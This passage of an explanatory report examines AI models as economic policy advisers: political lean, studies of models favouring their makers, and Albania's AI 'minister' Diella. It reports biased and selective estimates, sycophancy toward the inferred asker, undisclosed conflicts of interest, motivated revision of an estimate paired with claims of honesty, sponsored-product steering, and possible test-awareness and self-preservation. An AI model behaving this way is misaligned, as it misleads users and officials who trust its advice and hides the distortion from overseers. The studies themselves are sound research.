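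A model can show a gap like this without exaggerating the case for intervention overall. Suppose 58 of 100 findings favour intervention, and a model that has no information about them picks 58 at random to label "intervention". On average it will be right about 58% of the intervention findings and 42% of the market ones, a gap of 16 points, even though it chose "intervention" exactly as often as the evidence did. The real models came close to matching the overall split, with 59.5% of their answers on the intervention side, compared with 57.7% of the published results. When unsure, the models may default to what the literature usually finds.

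That habit would still mislead a minister in cases where the evidence goes against the usual finding. The literature may also be lopsided, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because economists choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to publish.

### Training text, human ratings and company instructions

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. If more of that text supports a larger welfare state than opposes it, the model becomes more likely to produce supportive sentences. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined samples of the training data behind three open models. About 5% of the documents from this first stage took a political side, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy areas, including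 welfare and economic liberalisation, the political balance of the text correlated strongly with that of the models' answers (0.88 on average). This doesn't prove that changing the text would change the answers.

Human ratings could add a lean in the next stage, when companies train the model on sample answers and on judgements of which answer is better. If raters prefer answers that share their politics, or that sound kinder, the model will produce more of them. The guidelines a company gives raters, or the principles it trains the model to follow, could have the same effect. A company could also add a lean on purpose. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that shift a model towards a chosen ideology by adjusting a small part of it.

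Researchers can separate the effect of the training text from that of the later stages by testing the same model before and after those stages. Lee and colleagues did this with two Qwen models. The gap between the two kinds of finding grew from 11.5 points after the first stage to 16.4 after the later training in the larger model, and from 9.9 to 20.3 in the smaller one. Much of the lean in these models was therefore present before any training on ratings or instructions, and the later training increased it. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for biases in general, which kept growing through each later stage.

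A model's lean on foreign affairs may come from the later stages of training, whereas the first stage seems to matter more for economics. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven models before and after the later training, asking which country had behaved more justifiably in invented disputes. Before it, six were close to neutral. Afterwards, six had moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region. An older Qwen model went from roughly even odds to favouring China by about 18 to 1.

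These comparisons can't separate the raters' influence from that of the company's instructions, because both act after the first stage and companies keep most of the details private. To separate them, an outsider would need to see the same raters work under two sets of guidelines. Companies' stated aims are a poor substitute for that evidence. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) quotes Meta's statement that leading models "historically have leaned left" and that it wants to remove the bias, along with xAI's plan for Grok to be an "anti-woke" alternative. Yet in the test by Lee and colleagues, Grok 3-mini had one of the larger gaps in favour of intervention, at 16.6 points. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), some studies place Grok with the left-leaning majority, while another found it was the only right-leaning model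 of eight.

### Questionnaires and real votes

Much of the older evidence for a left lean comes from political questionnaires written for people. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to one such questionnaire with their votes on real referendums. First, 66 models answered 67 questions from a Swiss election questionnaire, such as whether the country should have a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. All of them came out left of the average for 184 members of parliament. Then eight leading models voted on 48 national referendums, using the government's official summaries.

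The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict how it voted on the referendums.

Part of the shift comes from models that reject almost everything. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties in Switzerland more often support change, so a model that usually votes no will look less left-wing. In economic policy, rejecting most proposals would benefit people who do well under the existing rules.

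The language of the question also changed some answers. Mistral Large said yes to 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages 98% of the time. Alali and colleagues found similar instability in nine models on 24 political disputes, mostly about foreign affairs. The models kept the same position however they were asked in only 118 of 216 cases, and changing the language had the most effect.

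A model may also adjust its answers to the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. They measured whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans:

| What the person asking says | Questions on which answers were closer to Democrats' |
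|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

When asked what an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, and they usually guessed that the questioner was a researcher or pollster. Their usual left lean may therefore come partly from tailoring answers to an assumed academic. Users who say nothing about themselves still get left-leaning answers. But a finance minister who mentions a party in the prompt could get back that party's views, which would look like independent support.

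Bad questionnaires can't explain the whole lean. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models mention, put first and develop at length when they discuss an issue. All eight leaned left and favoured personal liberty, more strongly on social questions than on economic ones.

Companies also test for bias. *NewsBench* (2026) and *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) cite measurements that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025. Anthropic measured even-handedness between political sides, which is useful but doesn't rule out a lean in advice. A model could write equally good essays for and against a tax rise and still recommend the rise every time a minister asks it to choose.

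### Is the lean a defect?

Hagendorff argues that a left lean is the inevitable result of training models to be harmless and honest. Companies teach models to avoid harm and treat people fairly, values the left emphasises, but not to honour authority, loyalty or tradition, which matter more to conservatives. Honest answers can also sound partisan when one side disputes the science, as on climate change. On this view, removing the lean would make the models less safe or less truthful.

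The argument is more convincing for hate speech or vaccines than for economics. A higher minimum wage may help workers who keep their jobs and harm people who would otherwise have been hired. A model told to avoid harm still has to judge which effect is larger. An honest model would follow the evidence in either direction, but most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested did so less reliably when the evidence favoured markets. Anthropic strongly emphasises harmlessness and honesty, yet two of the three Claude models in that test showed no lean towards intervention, so the lean seems avoidable, at least on questions of economic fact.

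Another defence is that the models have learned what economists think. The match between the models' answers and the published findings gives this some support, and the case would be stronger if economists scored Chupilkin's packages and produced the same weights. But economists are experts on what a policy does, which gives them no special authority over how much inflation a country should accept to save jobs. A model that copied their preferences would still be making that choice for the public.

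If a model is wrong more often in one direction about the effects of policy, that is a defect its developer should try to correct. There is no correct lean in values, so the important thing is that the user knows about the model's lean and can change it.

### Invented reasons

Some researchers think leaning to one side is the lesser problem. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked them to write the most likely official justification for each. Another language model scored the results out of 5 by comparing them with the real explanatory documents.

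Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged just over 4.6 for overall closeness, while three open Llama models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0. All six did best on proposals that followed a standard template, such as those implementing a European Union directive. They did worst on proposals that arose from local politics, such as one that set aside money for a particular religious institution, for which they gave plausible but unfounded reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually found the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers and wrong dates.

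Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main danger to legislators is this kind of ignorance rather than a stable political lean. Their experiment shows that the danger exists, but it didn't measure whether the errors favoured one side, so it can't show which of the two is the greater danger. The scores may also overstate the models' performance, since longer answers tended to get higher marks and no answer scored below 3.

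A lean to one side is harder to catch than an invented article number, which a lawyer can check in a minute. Each answer may look reasonable on its own, and the lean shows only across many answers. The two problems could also combine. A model that doesn't know why a Romanian government wants a subsidy has to fall back on general patterns, which may favour one side.

### From a lean to a budget

Chupilkin's weights give an idea of how a lean could change a recommendation. Suppose a finance minister has two versions of a stimulus. The larger one keeps unemployment low but takes debt to 90% of GDP and inflation to 5%. The smaller one leaves unemployment high but keeps debt below 60% and inflation near 2%. If the two are otherwise the same, each model's choice depends on whether high unemployment costs more points than high debt and high inflation together:

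| Model | Points lost for high unemployment | Points lost for high debt and inflation | Implied choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 41.7 | 8.3 | Larger stimulus |
| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 24.5 | Larger stimulus |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 14.9 | Larger stimulus |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 | Larger stimulus |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.6 | 24.4 | Smaller stimulus |

The advice the minister received would depend on which company's model the ministry had bought, even though every model had the same forecasts. It could also depend on the role in the prompt. With the weights GPT-4o-mini used when prompted to act as a central bank governor, the penalty would be 22.5 points for debt and inflation together and 17.5 for unemployment, which would reverse its choice. These models are old, and newer ones may weigh the outcomes differently.

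In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four models to divide Spain's and Germany's social spending among 72 budget lines in twelve areas. On average, the models gave pensions 15% of the Spanish budget, whereas European countries typically spend 40% to 45% on them. In a budget of $390 billion, that would cut pensions by around $100 billion. The models gave housing almost 9%, compared with about 2% in reality.

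Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán point out that this doesn't look like an ordinary left lean, because the left usually defends pensions. They suggest that the models reflect what people talk about, such as the housing crisis, rather than what governments spend. The list of budget lines may explain just as much of the result. Pensions had 5 of the 72 lines and housing had 7, so an even split would give them 7% and 10%. GPT-4o gave pensions 8%. The models also had to fund education, which has no share in the European figures used for comparison. Whoever draws up the list of options may therefore influence the result without mentioning politics.

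Officials would notice if a third or more of the pension budget disappeared, but they might accept a smaller shift. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a politically biased model. Participants shifted their allocations towards the model's bias, whatever their party and largely without noticing. However, the models were deliberately biased, and the participants weren't officials with colleagues to check their work.

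None of these studies followed a model's advice through a finance ministry to a final budget. The evidence on cause and effect also covers only the direction of effects, but a tax recommendation depends on their size. A model could get every direction right and still recommend the wrong top rate because it misjudged how strongly high earners respond to tax.

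## Do AI systems favour the companies that make them?

A model might accidentally misjudge how people respond to a tax. But if the tax would fall on the company that made the model, a mistake in the company's favour would be worth money to it.

Some models favour their makers. The effect is usually small and rarely visible in a single answer, and it varies between companies and tasks.

### What AI companies have at stake

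Many policies that a finance ministry might ask a model about would affect the company that made the model. A tax on computing power or on the use of AI would cut the company's profits, as would a higher tax on capital, which includes data centres and chips. Cheaper electricity and subsidies for data centres would raise profits. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Competition law affects which rivals a company can buy. Controls on chip exports hinder Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which may help their American competitors. Governments are also customers, so a ministry could ask a model whether to buy more of its maker's products.

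Companies don't always argue for the policy that would earn them the most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2025 that governments might take about 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, and said this was not in his economic interest. A company's stake in a policy is a reason to test its model, but it doesn't show which policy the model will favour.

AI companies already influence policy by ordinary means. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) cite a 120% rise in the number of American lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Industry organisations had hired 85% of these lobbyists. The researchers also interviewed 17 policy experts from universities, government and civil society about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering the debate towards some problems and away from others.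 Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information that governments lack.

These figures reflect the experts' worries, not how often each method worked. Wei and colleagues also note that regulators need some industry involvement, because companies know things about AI that officials don't. The experts mostly feared weak or absent regulation, whereas Stigler's account of regulatory capture emphasised strict rules that keep out new competitors.

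A language model could do some of a lobbyist's work. When an official asks it for policy options or a summary of the evidence, its answer affects which options and evidence the official considers. Officials know who employs a lobbyist and can allow for it, but they may treat a model's answer as neutral analysis.

The bias need not involve a false statement. Suppose a country's data centres use 20 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, and the government is considering a levy of £10 per megawatt-hour. If demand stayed the same, the levy would raise £200 million a year. A model that assumes 10% of demand will move abroad will forecast £180 million, and one that assumes 30% will forecast £140 million. An official might find both figures reasonable, but the lower one makes the levy less attractive.

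### How models discuss their makers' scandals

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down bad news about their makers. They published their hypotheses and methods before running the main test, so they couldn't pick the analysis that gave the most striking result.

The researchers gathered two years of stories from the *New York Times* and Hacker News, a site where users share links about technology. A Gemini model helped them pick out the most controversial or damaging ones. They added some stories that four experts suggested, and some about the two Chinese companies because the search had found few about them. This gave them 206 negative stories about seven companies.

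The researchers then tested 21 models, three from each company, using 25 prompts. Some prompts asked whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company's chief executive. Others asked for a firm recommendation, such as whether the company needed more regulation. AI judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its language, content and completeness, with higher scores for answers more favourable to the company.

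A simple average of these marks would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals than others and some models are kinder about everyone. The partiality score adjusts for both. Here is a simplified example with invented marks, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Stories about company A | Stories about other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's models | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Other companies' models | 0.50 | 0.45 |

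Company A's models are 0.15 more favourable about A than about other companies. But other companies' models are also 0.05 more favourable about A, perhaps because its scandals are milder. Subtracting that 0.05 leaves a partiality of 0.10. A score of 1 would mean that a model was always entirely favourable about its maker and entirely unfavourable about everyone else, and −1 would mean the reverse.

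| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The results for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are very unlikely to be due to chance, but there was no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's score corresponds to roughly 0.6 of a point on the original five-point scale, and OpenAI's to less than 0.15. Finke and Casper argue that even small scores matter, because no usable model could come close to 1.

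In an example fairly close to economic policy, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model said no, and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits for using copyrighted data. The researchers chose this example because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek, but a fair-minded lawyer might have given the same answer, so the example would prove little on its own.

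The score also can't show whether a company's models describe it too favourably or its competitors' models describe it too harshly. Bias in the AI judges is a less serious concern. Finke and Casper found no sign that judges favoured their own makers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found no meaningful favouritism when AI judges assessed systems built on models from their own company.

For all four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial. Companies may be reducing the bias, or newer models may be better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. At least 23 answers from two Claude models included suspicions of some kind of test, such as an attempt to make them accept invented documents. But the stories had appeared after the models' training data ended, and treating them as possible fabrications may have made the models look more partial.

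### The AI bubble question

In a paired test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, with one irrelevant detail changed, to see whether that detail changes the answer. Because a model's answers vary even when the question stays the same, researchers have to repeat both versions many times and compare the averages.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, used this method to study cases in which a model's own values shift an answer against the user's wishes. In one test, the user is considering investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Only the company's name changes between versions. A crash would affect the whole industry, so the estimate should be about the same whether the user names Anthropic or OpenAI.

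The researchers used six company names and a version with no company, each in three wordings. They collected 1,000 answers to each of the 21 prompts, or 21,000 from each model.

They also ran a second test, because a model might reasonably think that someone investing in Anthropic wants to know about Anthropic's prospects. In this test, the user quotes a social media post that doubts whether language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The post tags a company, but the user asks whether *any* company will reach AGI with language models. A higher estimate is better for the companies building language models.

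The table shows how each model's estimates changed, in percentage points, when the prompt named that model's maker instead of another company. The last column averages the results for the three wordings.

| Model | Chance of a crash, average change | Chance of a crash, range across wordings | Chance of AGI from language models, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | −8.1 to −5.0 | +3.2 |
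| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | −4.9 to −1.1 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | −3.7 to −0.1 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 0 | −0.7 to +1.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | About 0 | −0.7 to +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | +0.5 to +1.7 | −3.9 |

The Claude models gave more optimistic answers when the prompt named Anthropic, the GPT models showed no consistent bias, and Gemini's answers were slightly more pessimistic when the prompt named Google. Differences of a few percentage points can matter in a budget. If a crash would cost a treasury £10 billion in tax revenue, lowering its estimated probability by 6.5 percentage points would reduce the expected loss by £650 million.

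The researchers also checked whether the models' reasoning, the working they produce before answering, disclosed the bias. They mostly relied on summaries, because companies don't usually publish the full reasoning of their closed models. In the bubble test, the Claude models' reasoning often mentioned that Anthropic had made them and that this created a conflict of interest. But admissions that the conflict had affected the estimate appeared in at most 3.2% of the reasoning for any model in either test. In the AGI test, most of the reasoning didn't mention the conflict.

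A user who reads about a conflict of interest knows to be careful, but can't tell from the warning how much to correct the estimate, or whether it needs correcting.

Betley and colleagues warn that many of the biases they found are small and that they didn't test high-stakes decisions. They also advise against using the results to rank companies. They developed most of their tests on Claude models, so they were more likely to keep questions that exposed a bias in Claude. A model with no measured bias might simply have no preference for its maker, and its other values could still affect its answers.

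### Choosing the evidence

Advice can also favour a company through the evidence it includes. In another test by Betley and colleagues, the user has an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another. The user asks only for relevant research papers, with a two-sentence summary of each.

Claude Fable 5 often cited a 2001 paper on how employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful. That idea supports taking the dull job. The model cited the paper in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also summarised the paper more favourably to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. In its reasoning, it mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 58% of cases where Anthropic made the offer. The other models almost never mentioned one, even though the other Claude models had a similar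 bias.

A ministry could run into the same problem if it asked for research on a tax that affected AI companies. Every paper in the answer might be real and every summary defensible, but the selection could still favour one side. Checking the references would not reveal this, because the omitted papers would not be listed.

In another test, two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, picked the best of four answers to each question. The same model had written all four, but the file randomly attributed them to different models. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs. Both agents also favoured the labels of more capable models, so some of the bias may come from a shortcut for judging quality rather than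 from loyalty. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both, which suggests that a government using AI to score bids should hide the bidders' names.

Values other than company loyalty can also affect a model's estimates. Betley and colleagues also asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them the result would decide whether a donation went to a good or a bad cause. In one case, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest. Official costings also multiply several uncertain numbers together, so a model that approved of a policy could make it look cheaper by revising those numbers in the same way.

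### When a model thinks it is someone else

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In the simplest, the researchers gave a model a list of positive and negative words and asked it to match each word with one of two AI systems. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own names with the positive words much more often than with the negative ones.

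The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for developers. The model often couldn't identify itself there, so they could assign it an identity. When told it was ChatGPT, it favoured OpenAI over Google for 98% of the words, compared with only 10% when told it was Gemini. The preference even appeared for a fictional model, Kingo, and its fictional maker.

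The effect was much smaller in realistic decisions. The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate security software on a seven-point scale, changing only which AI system powered the product:

| What GPT-4o was told | Rating if GPT powered the software | Rating if Gemini powered it |
|---|---|---|
| It is ChatGPT | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| It is Gemini | 5.60 | 5.88 |

In 20 of 24 such comparisons, the models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity. Telling them to be neutral made little difference. These were older models, and the word task forces a choice between two names, so it may exaggerate a weak preference. Still, a gap of 0.12 points out of seven could decide between two similar bids.

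Other tests rank the companies differently. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models to rank AI products and compared the rankings with performance benchmarks. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 places too high, and OpenAI's models promoted their maker the most. Yet GPT models showed no bias on the AI bubble question. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?*, reports that Michael Conklin found no systematic self-interest across 26 measurements of four chatbots. However, ChatGPT wrote that review, and its maker, OpenAI, has a stake in the answer. A model's bias towards its maker in one task is therefore a poor guide to its bias in another, and a good result on scandals wouldn't show that a model can give impartial advice on taxes.

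### Favouring the whole industry

Most of these tests compare one AI company with another, so they would miss a bias in favour of all AI companies. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models for such a bias. They first asked the models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, what business to start or where to invest. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place, and in 41% of the investment lists. This doesn't prove a bias, because AI might be a good choice.

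The researchers then asked the models to estimate salaries and compared the estimates with official US figures. The models overestimated pay by 11% in AI jobs and by 3.5% in closely matched jobs outside AI. In a paired test, giving a job an AI title while keeping every other detail the same raised the estimate by about 10%. The real difference in pay between the matched jobs was under 3%. All 11 models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for the matched jobs.

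This bias may come from enthusiasm about AI in the training text, some of which is industry publicity. A biased model could overstate the benefits of subsidising AI training courses or data centres. Comparing answers from several companies' models wouldn't reveal the bias if they all shared it.

### What the companies promise

Under OpenAI's published rules, a model must not "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by selective emphasis. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have, says Anthropic doesn't want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests" when deciding how to help people. xAI describes Grok as truth-seeking and politically neutral. DeepSeek says it uses automated and human review to reduce bias.

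Models from all four companies were partial in Finke and Casper's test. Google's and Alibaba's models showed no partiality, though Finke and Casper found no public statements from either company about conflicts of interest in its models. Seven companies are too few to conclude that promises make no difference, but a promise is clearly not enough evidence that a model is impartial.

Some of the promises also concern political bias rather than bias towards the company. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that OpenAI instructs its models not to have a political agenda. A model could follow that rule, or do well on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, and still favour its maker. Finke and Casper suggest that companies commit explicitly to impartiality about themselves and train models to disclose conflicts of interest.

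### Three possible explanations

Companies might create the bias on purpose, which would be technically easy. In 2025, an xAI executive confirmed that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that said Donald Trump or xAI's founder, Elon Musk, spread misinformation. *Ads in AI Chatbots* (2026) shows that models will often put a company's interests ahead of the user's. In 83% of cases, for example, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much.

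The evidence that companies deliberately trained models to play down scandals is much weaker. Finke and Casper point to a passage in Claude's constitution where Anthropic asks the model to avoid causing it legal or reputational harm. But the passage is about harm from Claude's own actions, such as giving a user dangerous help, rather than accurate discussion of a news story. Internal documents would be the best evidence of intent, especially the instructions companies give to the people who rate answers.

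The bias could also be a side effect of training. A company might train its model on staff documents that speak well of the company, or on a description of its mission. Claude's constitution discusses Anthropic's role in making AI safe and says that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success. OpenAI's rules tell models not to treat the company's revenue as a goal in itself. Betley and colleagues suggest that this difference might explain why Claude favoured its maker and GPT did not. It can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's models were partial in two of the other tests. A company could check whether documents about the company cause the bias by training one copy of a model with them and one without, then giving both the same paired test.

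A model might also favour its maker because it has acquired a preference for itself that extends to the company. The best evidence for this comes from experiments by Lehr and colleagues, in which GPT-4o preferred Google when it was called Gemini. OpenAI had no reason to train it to do that. But the preference could be a side effect of training on human writing, since people tend to speak well of themselves and their own groups. Finke and Casper raise a more worrying possibility, that a model might protect its maker's reputation to preserve itself or gain influence. If so, the bias should grow when the model's own future depends on the answer, and the model should try to hide it, but none of these experiments shows that.

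Researchers could learn more by combining two of the methods: telling Claude that it is ChatGPT, then asking the AI bubble question. If the more optimistic estimates moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the bias would depend on which AI the model identifies as. If they stayed with Anthropic, the cause would more likely be something Claude had learned about that company. Neither result would show whether anyone intended the bias.

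For a government, the main practical difference between an instructed bias and a learned one is how to correct it. A company can delete an instruction in minutes, but removing a learned bias may take further training. If that training penalised answers that disclose a bias, it might stop the disclosures without removing the bias.

### Nobody has tested taxes or budgets

None of these studies asked models about a tax or a budget, and no published study appears to have tested whether models favour their makers on either. The closest evidence comes from the prompt about regulating a company and the question about the AI bubble. Any bias in tax advice could be smaller, because tax questions often have established methods and published estimates. It could also be larger, because a tax directly affects a company's profits and the tax's effects are hard to check.

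A paired test would work well for measures aimed at a single company. Researchers could describe a proposed fine, merger or government contract, change only the company's name, and ask each model to estimate the cost to the public. They could then check whether the estimates shifted in favour of the model's maker.

Bias is harder to test for when a tax falls on the whole industry, because changing the company's name wouldn't change who pays. Researchers could compare an AI system's estimates for a levy on data centres with its estimates for the same levy on aluminium smelters, which also use a lot of electricity. But smelters and data centres may respond differently, so a gap between the estimates wouldn't prove bias. The researchers would need to know how much such levies had actually raised, as Trabelsi and colleagues knew the real salaries, and few countries have taxed data centres for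 long enough to provide those figures.

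## What has happened where governments gave AI a role in economic decisions?

The organization that runs an AI system can shape its advice as much as the company that built the model. This matters in Albania, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, where AI systems now have official titles. There is no good public evidence yet that any of these systems has improved an economic decision.

| | Albania | United Arab Emirates | Kazakhstan |
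|---|---|---|---|
| System and title | Diella, minister for public tenders | AI system with an advisory seat in the Cabinet | SKAI, voting member of a state fund's board |
| What it does | Works as a chatbot; its role in tenders is still in preparation | Assesses proposals that come before the Cabinet | Analyses rules and past board decisions |
| Who runs it | The state's IT agency | The government | The fund |
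| Is its advice public? | It has no known tender decisions to publish | No plan announced | No published votes known |
| Known results on economic decisions | None | None | None |

Most government use of AI is less visible than this. Usually an official asks a language model for help with a task, and outsiders can rarely tell when that has affected a policy.

### Albania's minister for tenders

Governments usually buy things like roads and computer systems through tenders, in which they publish their requirements, firms submit bids, and officials choose the winner. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI bot called Diella as a minister. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* reported that Diella would "manage and award all public tenders", and that the government gave no details of human oversight. When Rama presented Diella to parliament,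 opposition members shouted and banged on desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

Rama's case for Diella was a short version of the general argument for AI in policy. The Swiss journalist Nicole Anliker reports that Rama said Diella had no salary, no personal interests and no cousins to favour, and would help make tenders completely free of corruption. He also called it his daughter and "very loyal to her father". He was presumably joking, but a system loyal to the prime minister would have the kind of interest he said it lacked.

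The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). The agency also answers to Rama. *Albania's AI Turn* (Hasanaliaj, 2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Formally, it is Rama, because a presidential decree made him directly responsible for Diella.

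More than a year later, Diella still doesn't award tenders. In a speech on 17 November 2026, reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect documents before bidding. It would also oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. Diella was originally meant to make the decisions, but the government now says that people will make them, which reduces Diella's role to making recommendations.

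The timetable is also long. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said in an undated announcement, apparently from 2026, that the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

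Rama's speech included some good results for Albanian procurement. Purchases negotiated directly with a firm, without competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. Only 23% of contracts had a single bidder in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. But Diella wasn't evaluating bids in those years, so these figures, if accurate, are better evidence for ordinary reform than for AI.

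They also measure how many firms took part, which can differ from how many really competed. A tender with two bids counts as competitive even if one bidder never meant to win. Prosecutors are now investigating allegations of that kind at AKSHI.

### The investigation of Diella's makers

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest on suspicion of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that the prosecutors allege the group used violence and intimidation to make rival firms withdraw their appeals. The prosecutors also accused three businessmen of helping through fake invoices and sham bids.

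Prosecutors allege that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to stop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. Firms that won AKSHI contracts had unusually high profits, according to Tirana Times, which would fit a lack of competition but doesn't prove it.

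By August 2026 the director and deputy director faced charges of violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Two owners of technology companies also faced charges. Nobody had been indicted, and the investigation was continuing. Soon after the arrests, Rama responded that "we have to wait and see", according to Koha's *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin*.

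The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the system. It does show why an AI's lack of relatives is a weak guarantee against corruption. The people who choose its data and instructions may have relatives to favor, and in this case prosecutors suspect them of taking bribes.

An operator could influence a tender without touching the model. Suppose two firms bid to build a road, and the system scores each out of 100 for price and for experience:

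| | Price | Experience | Total if price counts for 70% | Total if price counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 60 | **88** | 80 |
| Firm B | 80 | 95 | 84.5 | **87.5** |

Whoever sets the weights for scoring bids can choose the winner, even if the system applies those weights correctly. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable. An audit would have to cover who set the weights and whether they had already seen the bids, because checking the arithmetic would not show whether the weights were chosen to favor a bidder.

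Diella would also have been little use against the main method that prosecutors allege. A system that evaluates bids can assess only the bids and appeals that firms submit, so a firm that withdraws after a threat is left out of the comparison. In the 23% of contracts with a single bidder, there is no other bid to compare.

AI could still help in a different role, by searching years of tenders for suspicious patterns. It might find that one agency's losing bidders kept withdrawing their appeals, or that the same two firms always bid together. Investigators could then interview the firms. But this would work only if someone outside the agency ran the system, because AKSHI's managers would have had a strong incentive to ignore its warnings.

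### The Emirati Cabinet's 32 advisers

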